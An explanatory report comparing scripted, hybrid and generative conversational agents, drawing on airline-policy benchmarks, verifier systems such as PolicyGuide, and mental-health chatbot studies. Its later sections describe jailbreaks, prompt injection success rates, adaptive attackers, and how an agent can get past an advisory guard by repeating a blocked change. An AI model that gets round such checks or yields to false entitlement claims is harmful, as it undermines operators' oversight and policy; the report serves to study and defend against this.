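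If the customer asked for a refund before proving their identity, the verifier would stop at the identity step and instruct the agent to ask for the booking number. PolicyGuide also intercepts the agent's first unauthorised attempt to change data after each customer message, but only the first, so an agent that ignored the warning and tried again before the next message would succeed. The verifier's judgements also come from a model. PolicyGuide is therefore good evidence about guidance but weaker evidence about enforcement by code.

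With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, mean pass^4 across three domains rose from 0.42 to 0.62. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the score rose from 0.19 to 0.61. Airline rose from 0.46 to 0.62, and retail did not change significantly (0.60 to 0.61).

Kang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of rules in each policy. They marked by hand every requirement that must follow the result of an earlier one. These made up 54% of the requirements in telecom and less than 5% in airline and retail. To collect an overdue bill, for example, the telecom agent must send a payment request, wait for the customer to accept it, take the payment and then check that the bill shows as paid. Most retail rules are conditions that the agent can check in any order before it acts.

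Another experiment separated the effect of the graph from that of the verifier that reads it. It used all 50 airline tasks and 40 each from retail and telecom, and the scores are again pass^4.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.460 | 0.575 | 0.250 |
| Graph in the agent's own prompt | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.325 |
| Verifier with the policy as text | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.350 |
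| Verifier with the graph | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.675 |

Giving the agent the graph to read helped little, and in retail it reduced the number of tasks the agent completed reliably from 23 to 14 out of 40. This agrees with the checklist result in the procurement study, where a model could have an accurate description of the procedure and still not follow it. A verifier with only the policy text didn't help much either, so most of the benefit required both the graph and something outside the agent to track the agent's position in it.

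*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes an earlier, simpler safeguard from the same team. A second model reviews each call that would change data, together with the whole conversation, and either approves the call or sends it back with a reason. On the airline tasks, this raised GPT 5.4's pass^4 from 0.46 to 0.58, and every gain came from requests that the agent should have refused. In telecom, the score rose only from 0.193 to 0.202. Many of the repairs there happen on the customer's own phone, so a guard that checks only the agent's changes may have nothing to inspect.

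The tests also included ToolGuard, a set of Python checks that read a function's inputs but not the conversation. It improved GPT 5.4's results slightly. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, it lowered pass^4 from 0.720 to 0.580 because it blocked many changes that the policy allowed. On tasks where the customer was entitled to a change, Sonnet's score fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

The lack of a transcript accounts for much of this. When the researchers removed the dialogue from a model-based verifier's input, it approved no changes in any of the 104 runs where a change was right. The inputs to cancel_reservation don't show whether the customer said yes, so an airline that wants its code to enforce confirmation has to record the customer's answer as data first.

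There is strong reason to doubt that the telecom gain is a general result. In these experiments, GPT 5.4 completed 38% of the telecom tasks on a single attempt without guidance and 87% with PolicyGuide. Yet LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a public leaderboard, lists the same model at 98.9%. The simulated customer and the marking may differ, but the amount of reasoning probably matters too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports at least one of the model's headline results at a very high reasoning setting, and in the procurement study reasoning alone raised the 235B model from 0.38 to 0.80. PolicyGuide may have fixed failures that the model wouldn't have made with more reasoning.

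But the leaderboard can't settle that, because it doesn't score the order of the steps. Two of PolicyGuide's developers separately wrote out the order that the telecom policy requires, agreed on a final version, and used it to mark 160 runs from each system. GPT 5.4 reached the right result with every step in order in 17.5% of runs without guidance and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. Only 35% of the unguided runs that reached the right result had every step in order. A model could therefore be scored as correct on nearly every telecom task and still skip consent or the final check in many of them.

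The guidance adds $0.34 to $0.56 to the cost of each task. Conversations also take more than five times as long, which might be acceptable in a chat window but hardly on the phone.

### One long prompt or one step at a time

In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of giving a model a procedure. They work at Observe.AI, which runs automated customer service for call centres. Their benchmark, JourneyBench, contains 703 simulated conversations across online shopping, loan applications and telecommunications.

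One agent received the whole procedure in a single prompt, with the branches written as if-then statements and all the tools available from the start. The other was a state machine. At each step, the model saw only the current step's instructions and tools, and code chose the next step from the result of each tool call.

An agent scores zero for a conversation if it leaves out a tool call, adds one or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score is the share of inputs it filled in correctly. Overall, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.564 with the long prompt and 0.717 as a state machine, but the difference depended on what happened in the conversation.

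| GPT-4o | One long prompt | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has every detail and the tools work | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer is missing a detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |

The state machine had no advantage when everything went to plan, but it did better when the model needed to stop. With the long prompt, the model often went on to later steps despite a failed lookup or a missing number, while the state machine kept it at the current step. The airline most needs its identity rule to hold in these cases, because a customer who can't give the security code may be an impostor.

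The structure also compensated for a weaker model. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.649 when run as a state machine, higher than the larger GPT-4o scored with the long prompt. The state machine also raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 0.253 to 0.578.

All four models in the study date from 2024. Balaji and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the result, since their employer uses the state-machine design to handle more than 6,000 calls a day. The test may also favour the state machine, because the expected sequence of calls came from the same graph that it followed. Any agent that sensibly departed from the graph would have scored zero. They left out agents that reason before each action because those were too slow for live customers. That is a fair commercial decision, but it excludes the agents most likely to have closed the gap.

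### Does the gap close as models improve?

Supporters of free generation can say that these three studies mostly measured weak models, or good ones that did little reasoning. In the procurement study, the strongest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, got all 32 episodes right when it reasoned before each turn and worked from the transcript alone, once its instructions specified that each step happens only once. On the airline tasks, PolicyGuide raised GPT 5.4's score by 16 points, from 0.46, but Sonnet 4.6's by only 6, from 0.72. Sierra's *τ-Voice* reports a similar improvement in voice systems, whose best score rose from 30% to 67% in about eight months, and 29 of those points came with a model that reasons.

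Structure also adds errors that a better model can't remove. If the code misidentifies a request and gives the wrong instruction, a model that follows instructions more reliably is more likely to carry it out. The Python checks made Sonnet 4.6 perform worse because the model was already right more often than the checks were. If models keep improving, more companies will have models that are right more often than their checks, and they will get better results by removing some of the structure.

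This argument is persuasive about average success but much less so about rules that must hold every time. Even DeepSeek's perfect result, 32 successes in 32 attempts, is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9%, so it is weak evidence about rare mistakes. The same model, with the same reasoning, got only 16 of 32 right when it hadn't been told that each step happens once. A capable model may follow a stated rule very well, but it can't be relied on to supply one that is missing from the policy. Somebody has to write a gate's rules too, and could leave out the same one, but the work of writing them may expose the omission.

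The harder benchmarks don't clearly support either side. Many of the failures behind the 41.6% and 51.3% figures may have nothing to do with order or permission, so the figures don't necessarily prove that models still can't be trusted with a procedure, as supporters of structure could argue. In the Salesforce tests, systems usually avoided what was forbidden but failed at something they were supposed to do. Better models are the more promising remedy for that, though a verifier like PolicyGuide's might also help by prompting an agent to take a step it would otherwise omit.

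Structure can guide a model through a long procedure, with checklists, directives or a prompt for each step, and it can block an action when a recorded fact rules it out. The guidance seems likely to lose much of its value as models reason better, although companies that want cheap or fast models may keep it for longer. Blocking will probably remain useful, because a gate that checks identity before a refund takes almost no compute and doesn't have to interpret what anyone wrote. Even if a model skipped the check only once in 100,000 conversations, an airline would have little reason to remove the gate.

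### No script in the comparison

These studies all examine ways of steering a language model. None includes a fully scripted system, so they can't show whether the airline's state machine would beat a hybrid or a freely generating model on the same customers.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing a script when they checked their gate by replacing the agent with a program that had no memory and attempted every step the user requested. Behind the gate, this program scored 1.00 with the exact project graph and 0.99 with the graph that a model had compiled. When requests are clear, the program carrying out the steps needs no intelligence to keep them in order. The drop to 0.78 with reworded requests suggests that a scripted system would struggle with them too, since it also has to work out which step the customer means.

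A fair comparison would need to score more than the final booking records. In 24 of τ²-Bench's 50 airline tasks, the right response is to refuse. A script that transferred every customer to a person and never changed a booking would leave the records correct in all 24, every time. Scored only on the records, it would have a pass^4 of 0.48, slightly above the 0.46 that GPT 5.4 achieved without guidance, even though it would have helped none of the 26 customers who were entitled to a change.

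## What each approach does with input nobody anticipated

The gate in the procurement study made more mistakes once users stopped phrasing their requests in fixed templates. Script designers face the same problem on a larger scale, because they have to provide for everything a person might say at every point in a conversation, including things the designers did not anticipate.

### How many situations a script has to cover

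Suppose an organisation wants a script for a task with 15 steps, and each step can be open, done or cancelled. A plain state machine needs one state for each combination, so the number of states is

3¹⁵ = 14,348,907

The airline's machine had nine states and eight inputs, so its transition function had to cover 72 pairs of state and input. With the same eight inputs, this machine would have about 115 million pairs.

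A designer would avoid drawing such a graph by storing the status of each step in its own slot and writing a few rules for each step, such as one that allows the system to place an order only after the user has selected a vendor. Fifteen slots and their rules fit on a couple of pages, but the slots can still hold more than 14 million combinations, and the system needs something sensible to say in every combination that a conversation can reach.

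Strict rules about order do put some combinations out of reach. Suppose each step requires the one before it, and nobody can cancel a finished step. The finished steps then always form an unbroken run from the start. If k steps are finished, each of the other 15 − k is either open or cancelled, so the total is

2¹⁵ + 2¹⁴ + … + 2⁰ = 65,535

That is far fewer, but still more than anybody could read through.

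A program can still check the order of steps by inspecting the rules, without visiting all these situations. Checking that each sentence makes sense is much harder, because that can depend on the whole combination. For example, "Let's compare the quotations you received" would confuse a user who had cancelled the request for quotations and picked a vendor anyway.

### Interruptions

Digressions cause a different problem, because a plain state machine stores only its current state. If a customer asks about baggage in the middle of a cancellation, the state has to record where the conversation should resume. The airline's machine waits for customer input in four of its states, so the designer would need four copies of the baggage answer, each leading back to a different state.

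If the customer can also interrupt the baggage answer and expects to return to both subjects, more copies are needed. With two kinds of interruption, nested ten deep, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of unfinished tasks, and each needs its own state. Without a limit on the nesting, no finite number of states is enough. Once there are more possible lists than states, two customers with different unfinished tasks must share a state, and the machine will resume the same task for both.

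A stack of unfinished tasks, like the one in Rasa's CALM, solves this. Few customers would nest their questions ten deep, so the main practical benefit is that nobody has to draw the copies. But a stack doesn't show whether the customer still wants to finish the task underneath. A customer who asks about moving to a later flight halfway through a cancellation may no longer want to cancel.

With free generation, nobody has to design any of this, because the model receives the whole conversation each time it replies. Depending on its training, it may return to the cancellation at the right moment or adjust if the customer has changed their mind.

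### Technical support in 2007

Commercial scripts became very large. *Technical Support Dialog Systems* (Acomb, Bloom and colleagues, 2007) described three generations of phone systems, all built from "dialog modules". Each module gets one piece of information from the caller, repeating the question and dealing with silence if necessary. The early systems, which tracked packages or gave flight times, had about ten modules. Banking and ticket-booking systems had about a hundred. Technical support systems for internet and cable television had thousands, and a call could last dozens of turns.

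Those modules were useful only if the system could work out what was wrong. Callers described symptoms, such as not being able to get onto the web, and some couldn't tell their modem from their router. The designers couldn't list every symptom in advance, because new devices brought new faults, which the company discovered only by studying what callers said.

Acomb and colleagues took 97,236 utterances that callers had made to an earlier cable television system and sorted them into a list of 79 symptoms, ranging from a vague problem with the TV to an error code when ordering a film. They trained a classifier to recognise these symptoms and tested it on 10,332 other utterances. When the caller's problem was on the list, the classifier chose the right symptom 81% of the time. Another 1,010 utterances fitted nothing on the list. The classifier rejected only 249 of these, about a quarter, and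 assigned a symptom to the other 761.

This is a serious weakness in the completeness principle, which Pieraccini, who co-wrote the paper, had helped formulate two years earlier. A designer can send every message labelled *other* to a human agent, but that helps only if the classifier uses the label. Most of the messages nobody anticipated would have gone down a branch meant for something else.

The next safeguard was a confirmation question. In a separate analysis of 895 calls to an internet support line, callers answered yes or no to a wrong symptom in 181 calls, and in 118 of those they said yes. Most of these errors were mild, such as a general internet problem in place of a slow connection, and a customer should find it easier to spot a wrong flight than a wrong symptom. Still, two-thirds is a high failure rate for a step meant to catch mistakes.

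Those classifiers ignored word order, and a current language model would do much better on both tests. But the difficulty remains for any system that has to match a message to an item on a fixed list, including a hybrid like CALM.

### Tessa

Misplaced replies can do more harm in health care. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa, a chatbot that took women at risk of an eating disorder through an introduction and eight written conversations. The researchers chose a script partly to control the replies. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 comments, and the researchers checked the transcripts for faults every month.

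Tessa's most common fault was that it couldn't understand or respond properly to replies its writers hadn't expected. At one point it asked users to list things that made them feel good about themselves. One person wrote, "I hate my appearance, my personality sucks", and added that they had no friends or achievements. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!"

In state-machine notation, the reply to a message u in state s is λ(δ(s, c(u))), where c assigns the message a label. Two messages with the same label therefore get the same reply in that state. Tessa's script had one standard reply to this question, so it gave the same praise to a user who listed her talents and a user who hated herself.

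Other questions had the same flaw. When Tessa asked one user when they had felt best about their body, the user answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones". Tessa called it "awesome" that they could remember feeling confident. Another user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal, and Tessa told them to pat themselves on the back. Bickmore and colleagues had reported a similar mistake in 2018, when Woebot replied cheerfully to a suicide plan.

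Tessa could also overreact to a user's wording. One user, describing conversations about her body, said "I'm only hurting myself", which triggered a crisis module that asked about suicidal thoughts. She said no, but the conversation looped until she wrote "I broke the bot" and left. When another user said they could change the subject to deal with negative talk about bodies, Tessa treated this as a request to talk about something else.

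The researchers replaced most of the general praise with neutral statements. They wrote separate replies for some negative and uncertain answers, and used an algorithm from X2AI, the company that supplied the software, to tell these apart from positive ones. They also switched off trigger phrases that the programme didn't need, but kept the crisis module. After many of these changes, they reviewed 26,305 lines of users' comments from 10 March 2020 onwards and found only several minor errors, none of which they thought had harmed anyone's experience.

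Reviewing transcripts can improve a script, and in the study by Chan and colleagues the reading took no more than about 60 hours over six months. But the evidence for the size of the improvement is weak. The researchers gave no error rate for the earlier period, had no fixed standard for what counted as an error, and didn't measure whether reviewers agreed. The people who rewrote the replies also judged the results.

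Some of the errors disappeared because the rewrite made Tessa's replies vague enough to follow any answer, which also left them unable to deal with a dangerous one. For example, a user whose goal was not to eat would get "Thanks for taking the time to think about this". That reply no longer praises the plan, but it doesn't address it either, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

They also warn that errors increase exponentially as conversations get longer. They didn't measure this, but the number of possible conversations does grow exponentially. X2AI's algorithm sorted messages into positive, negative and unsure, so 15 turns allow 3¹⁵ different histories, the same 14 million as before. A script stays manageable by ignoring most of that history, which is one reason its replies can miss the point.

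### Was Tessa a script?

The National Eating Disorders Association suspended Tessa in 2023 after it gave users harmful dieting advice. In their August 2023 editorial, *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West argued that Tessa and similar chatbots were "not truly rule-based" because Tessa included a proprietary AI algorithm. They cited inappropriate replies, such as the one about great qualities, as evidence.

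That reply is a poor example, because Chan and colleagues describe it as a standard sentence in the script, and the algorithm was part of their solution. The same transcripts contain better support for Sharp and colleagues. When one user declined a challenge with "No, sorry", Tessa misclassified the answer as positive and replied "Great!"

Chan and colleagues call Tessa a hybrid because it combined rules with some features of AI. But in the version they studied, people had written the replies, and the algorithm only helped to select one. That is close to the classical design, in which a trained classifier interprets the message and a script determines the reply. The great-qualities reply is therefore fair evidence against scripts, and the misread refusal is evidence against the classifiers that most scripts need if people can type freely.

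### Woebot with and without a language model

Woebot's makers tested using a language model for some of the chatbot's writing. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 adults to a scripted or a generative version for two weeks. Both versions asked how the user was feeling and what the problem was, restated the problem and asked if the restatement was correct. They then led the user through an exercise in challenging negative thoughts. Users in a good mood got a gratitude exercise instead.

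| | Generative version | Scripted version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems restated correctly | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Satisfaction (out of 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the program after two weeks (out of 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Average number of exchanges | 267 | 342 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that a model copes better with whatever people type. Users themselves judged whether the program had understood them. People will accept a vague or slightly wrong restatement, as the callers to the internet support line did, so the model's 98% may be too high. But users judged both versions by the same standard, and the scripted one still failed almost a third of the time.

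This large difference in understanding had no visible effect on satisfaction or bond, probably in part because misunderstanding a problem had little consequence for the user. This limited version of Woebot had only one tool for negative moods, so a user whose problem it misunderstood still went on to the same exercise. In an airline's system, a similar mistake could lead to a different flight. The trial was also too small for its investigators to plan a statistical test of differences between the groups, and two weeks is a short time to form or lose a bond with a program.

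After the trial, the study team read all 2,207 replies that the model had generated. None broke the guardrails, which banned medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. Four replies were undesirable in other ways. Three of these were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth went to someone who had said only that they felt hungover. It said that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". (What zero failures in 2,207 replies implies about the true rate is a separate statistical question.)

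Every listed author worked for Woebot Health, which makes the program, and the reviewers came from the same team. The main model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from 2022, so a current model would probably write better replies.

The generative version was also a hybrid. One classifier looked for signs that users might harm themselves or others, and kept those messages from reaching the model. Another detected off-topic messages and steered the user back. The prompt contained further rules, a filter from Microsoft's Azure service checked for harmful content, and code searched each reply for banned words before sending it. Campellone and colleagues stress that participants never interacted with the model directly. Their result is evidence for a model used within a fixed sequence of exercises, with checks on its input and output, and offers little evidence of what the same model would have done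 alone.

### Reviews of the health trials

Many more trials have compared a chatbot with a book, usual care or a waiting list. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress and Promoting Health Behaviors* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 of them in adolescents and young adults. It distinguished rule-based chatbots from retrieval-based ones, which select a reply from a stored collection, as Amazon's template ranker did. Retrieval-based chatbots had the most consistent effects overall and the strongest and most reliable effect on depression. Rule-based chatbots had a smaller but significant effect on depression. Generative chatbots had the largest average effect on distress overall, but their effect on depression was too uncertain to be significant. Only three trials had tested generative chatbots.

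In six of the trials, users complained that the chatbot couldn't handle open-ended or unexpected replies. Under the review's classification, four of those chatbots were retrieval-based and two were rule-based. So the kind of chatbot with the most reliable benefits also drew complaints about unanticipated input. A therapy programme can apparently help people on average even when it misunderstands some of what they say.

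*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies. The table gives the improvement over the control groups in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
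| Language model | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |

The estimates for language models are higher, but their intervals include both serious harm and very large benefit. Only the rule-based effect on depression is statistically significant, and barely. These results don't show that scripts work and language models don't.

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included more trials because it counted hybrids with a generative part. Across its 14 trials, the average effect was 0.30 and barely significant, and the true effect in a new setting would probably lie between −0.85 and 1.67. The newest review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), found a significant improvement in depression but not in anxiety. Only two of its ten trials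 tested a generative system, and the other eight used retrieval-based ones.

These reviews can't show which design is better, because none of the trials they pooled compared one kind of chatbot with another. A difference in results between two groups of trials may come from the patients, the length of treatment or the control group. The reviews also disagree on how to classify the same chatbot. Feng and colleagues classify the version of Woebot in the original 2017 trial as rule-based, while Yuan and colleagues classify it as retrieval-based.

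### Direct comparisons from 2026

The best recent experiment tested chatbots that help people set personal goals, such as running a marathon or learning to program. Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, randomly assigned 543 people to one of five chatbots. The simplest asked two fixed questions. The second followed a script that guided people step by step towards a specific goal and a plan for acting on it. The third added suggestions written by a language model to that script, the fourth instead added a model's feedback on what the person had written, and the fifth added both.

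The scripted guidance improved people's goals and plans, and feedback improved them further, but the suggestions had no effect on the main measures of goal quality. A script can ask everyone when and where they will act, but it can't recognise that an answer such as "when I have time" is too vague. A model can recognise this and ask for the missing detail. The results support the fairly narrow claim that a model adds most when it responds to the user's own words. None of the chatbots made people more committed to their goals or more determined to act on them, and the experiment didn't follow up to see whether people acted on their goals.

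*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of daily messages encouraging physical activity, supports the same conclusion. Participants received messages written by five methods and rated those from language models as significantly more helpful than templates. In one version, an algorithm learned by trial which persuasive technique to use, but this didn't raise the ratings further. The study recommends that designers concentrate on acknowledging the person's circumstances.

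*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three coaches trying to get people to exercise: a script, a language model called Aimi, and a person with basic training. The coaches used motivational interviewing, which relies on reflecting back what the client says. An expert who rated the transcripts found a median of 0.84 reflections per question for Aimi, 0.62 for the human coach and 0.25 for the script. At the median, two-thirds of Aimi's reflections were complex, meaning they went beyond repeating the client's words, compared with half of the human's and none of the script's.

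Users' ratings of the three coaches didn't differ significantly. They found the script efficient and structured but lacking in depth. They found Aimi adaptive, but said it was sometimes too long-winded and reflected too much. With only 18 participants and one expert, all these results are tentative. The participants were also pretending to be inactive, though 12 of them actually met the recommended level of exercise. And they could answer the script only by choosing from set replies, so they couldn't give it input it wasn't written to handle.

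Aimi is another hybrid. Code moves it through four stages of the interview, and it uses separate model calls to detect two kinds of unexpected message. If the client brings up something like stress at work, Aimi acknowledges it and brings the conversation back to exercise. If the client starts to doubt their goal while making a plan, the code goes back a stage. The designers had to anticipate that clients would go off topic or change their minds, but not what they would say.

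It is less clear whether such structure improves a generative system's results. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 147 adults to a structured AI therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment. Compared with no treatment, both chatbots reduced depression scores by about the same amount. The trial was a small pilot, and fewer than half of the app group finished their sessions, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the two.

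### Approved sentences and fitting ones

Someone has approved every sentence in a script, but a sentence may still not suit the person who receives it. Tessa's scripted praise, for example, became harmful only when it went to someone who couldn't think of any good qualities to list.

A reply can also make the user feel understood but break a rule. A model might promise a refund to the customer who will miss a wedding because the airline moved the flight, even though the airline's policy doesn't allow it. A gate could stop the payment, but to stop the promise, the airline would also have to check what the model writes.

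Code can test some rules using a few recorded facts, such as the time of the booking, but judging whether a reply fits may require the whole conversation and some knowledge of people. Woebot's remark about drinking and good memories got through because no guardrail covered it.

Models also misjudge what suits a user, even when they follow a procedure well. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, turned a scripted therapy chatbot into a long prompt for GPT-4o. In early tests, the model followed the treatment less closely when it had more freedom in conversation, so they told it to go through seven phases in order. It completed all seven in each of 48 test sessions, and clinical experts rated its messages as very safe, at 5.9 out of 6. It was weakest at judging whether an activity, plan or reward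 was suitable and realistic for the patient. Another copy of GPT-4o simulated the patients and was usually very cooperative, so the sessions hardly tested how the chatbot would handle a difficult patient.

A designer can also keep the script for expected messages and use a language model only for the rest. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes a simulated child that volunteers for a children's helpline can practise with. If a volunteer's message doesn't match any intent on the list, a component called the bypass passes it to a language model. The purely rule-based version responds to the same message with a stock line about what the child currently wants.

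An airline could copy this arrangement and withhold the booking tools whenever the bypass is in use, so that a badly judged reply couldn't cancel anything. But the system would first have to recognise that a message wasn't on its list. The cable television classifier recognised only one such message in four. A current model should do much better, but any message it fails to recognise will still get a scripted reply meant for a different message.

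## Whether a user can talk the system past its limits

Most people whose messages a system misreads are trying to be understood, but a few want something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a three-day-old booking, and will reword their request until the system grants it. A jailbreak is a message or series of messages with which a user gets a model to do what its training or instructions forbid. An attacker outside the conversation can try prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, so that it follows them as if they came from its operator or user.

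Scripts don't follow hidden instructions, but people can cheat them in other ways. The table compares four attempts to cheat the airline. In the table's hybrid system, a gate checks identity and the refund rule against the airline's own records.

| | Script | Model with tools and no gate | Hybrid with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer argues for a refund that isn't due | Fails, but may reach a human agent | May succeed | Gets no money, but may get a promise |
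| An impostor has the real customer's booking number and security code | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Someone hides instructions in text the system reads | Fails | May succeed | Can trigger only actions the gate allows |
| A customer exploits a loophole in the policy | Succeeds every time | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |

### What an attacker can reach

A designer can find the script's worst case with the same search that checked it against the policy. Even an attacker who can make the classifier produce any label that a customer's message could receive can't produce *match* or *due*, which come from the airline's computers. This attacker can reach only START, IDENTIFY and AGENT when using someone else's booking without a security code. With their own three-day-old booking, they can also reach a cancellation without a refund, but never REFUND.

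Anyone can reach a human agent by typing something the script can't classify. A persuasive customer can then argue with that agent, who may have the authority to make exceptions.

The script's wording is almost as secure as its order of steps. The script can't produce a sentence it doesn't contain, but if a template repeats a name exactly as the customer typed it, the customer writes part of the reply. The airline can prevent this by filling the template's gaps only from its own records.

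Loopholes are harder to close, because the system is following its instructions. Under the airline's rules, a traveller could hold a seat for weeks at no cost by booking it, cancelling within 24 hours for a full refund and booking it again. The script would approve every refund. A model with access to the account's history might detect the pattern, but the policy would still require it to give the refund.

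In a hybrid system, the obvious target is the component that interprets messages or assesses whether the customer has met a condition. A convincing story can defeat the identity check only if the model, rather than the airline's lookup, determines whether the customer has passed.

### How often current models give way

Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic's reported prompt-injection tests for four kinds of task, OpenAI's for one and Google's for none. In September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. It announced their successors in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

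Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Less serious failures were more common, especially in longer conversations. Without a system prompt, the model declined 99.7% of single harmful requests about elections. In a separate set of conversations where the user kept pressing over several turns, it responded appropriately 90% of the time. One user repeatedly asked for a list of invented political supporters. The model refused each time, but while refusing, it described how to make such a list.

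The model is also somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. That matters to an airline, because a customer can always claim that a supervisor has approved a refund.

Anthropic reports that five of 7,124 prompt injection attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, or about 0.07%. The attempts came from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on many models.

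An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A system has to resist every attempt to talk it past its limits, and pass^k measures this kind of consistency. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.7% after ten attempts and 1.0% after fifteen. The best model from another developer reached 9.2% after fifteen, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic left out models that competitors had attacked directly, because the benchmark is unfair to them, but it couldn't be sure which safeguards the other developers' models had.

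Anthropic points out that fixed collections of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts. In September, the figure was 4.8%. Gray Swan's test had gained 670 attacks by then, although some of its other conditions had changed too.

Anthropic therefore also uses attackers that adapt. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. In the browser test, the attacks come from earlier work against an older Claude model, with ten attempts per scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

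| | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |

The safeguards include probes that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. In the browser test, a classifier also blocks dangerous actions. The probes cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate by more than three-quarters, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic treats this result as a stress test rather than a forecast, because few real attackers would have that many attempts or the chance to train on their exact target.

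Part of Fable 5.1's weakness in coding came from another safeguard, a classifier that passes requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when it detects a possible cybersecurity risk. That happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger attacker's test, and every successful attack came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but those may have been the weaker attempts, since the classifier had already removed the suspicious ones. Still, any hybrid that passes difficult messages to another component has a similar problem, because an attacker only has to defeat the weakest component they can reach.

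These rates are much too high for a company to assume that a model will always resist. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Customers who lie about what they are owed

Gray Swan's benchmark tests whether attackers can cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or destroying files. A customer trying to get a refund wants something the airline gives other people every day, so training a model to avoid harm may not help much.

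Kang and colleagues tested this kind of pressure on PolicyGuide, their system in which a second model tracks the policy and advises the agent. Simulated users made false claims about what they were entitled to, trying to get changes that an airline's policy forbids. Each system attempted 20 tasks, four times each. The users succeeded in 20.0% of trials against GPT 5.4 without a guard, 12.5% with the team's earlier safeguard, PolicyGuard, and 8.7% with PolicyGuide.

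PolicyGuide cut the number of successful attacks by more than half, from 16 to 7 in 80 trials. Kang and colleagues describe this as preventing 91.3% of attacks, but the unguarded agent already resisted 80%. PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard differed by only three trials, which could easily be chance. If 1,000 customers a month tried these attacks on a real airline using PolicyGuide and succeeded as often as the simulated ones, about 87 would still get something they weren't owed.

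The improvement probably comes from a rule that PolicyGuide's verifier should accept a fact about eligibility only if the result of a tool call confirms it, so a customer's claim isn't enough. But the verifier is a model and can misapply the rule.

Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can get past the advisory version they tested by ignoring its advice and immediately repeating a blocked change. An agent that a customer has already persuaded seems more likely to do that. The system also lets the agent continue if the verifier fails because of a technical error.

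The team suggests stricter versions that would block repeated attempts, stop when the verifier fails, and use ordinary code for rules that developers can state formally. They warn against relying on PolicyGuide as the only control on high-stakes actions.

### Does some prompt always work?

Better training could reduce these success rates, but there is a mathematical argument that it can't make a model completely safe. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that people often summarise as the claim that if a model has any chance of behaving in some way, there is a prompt that will bring that behaviour out.

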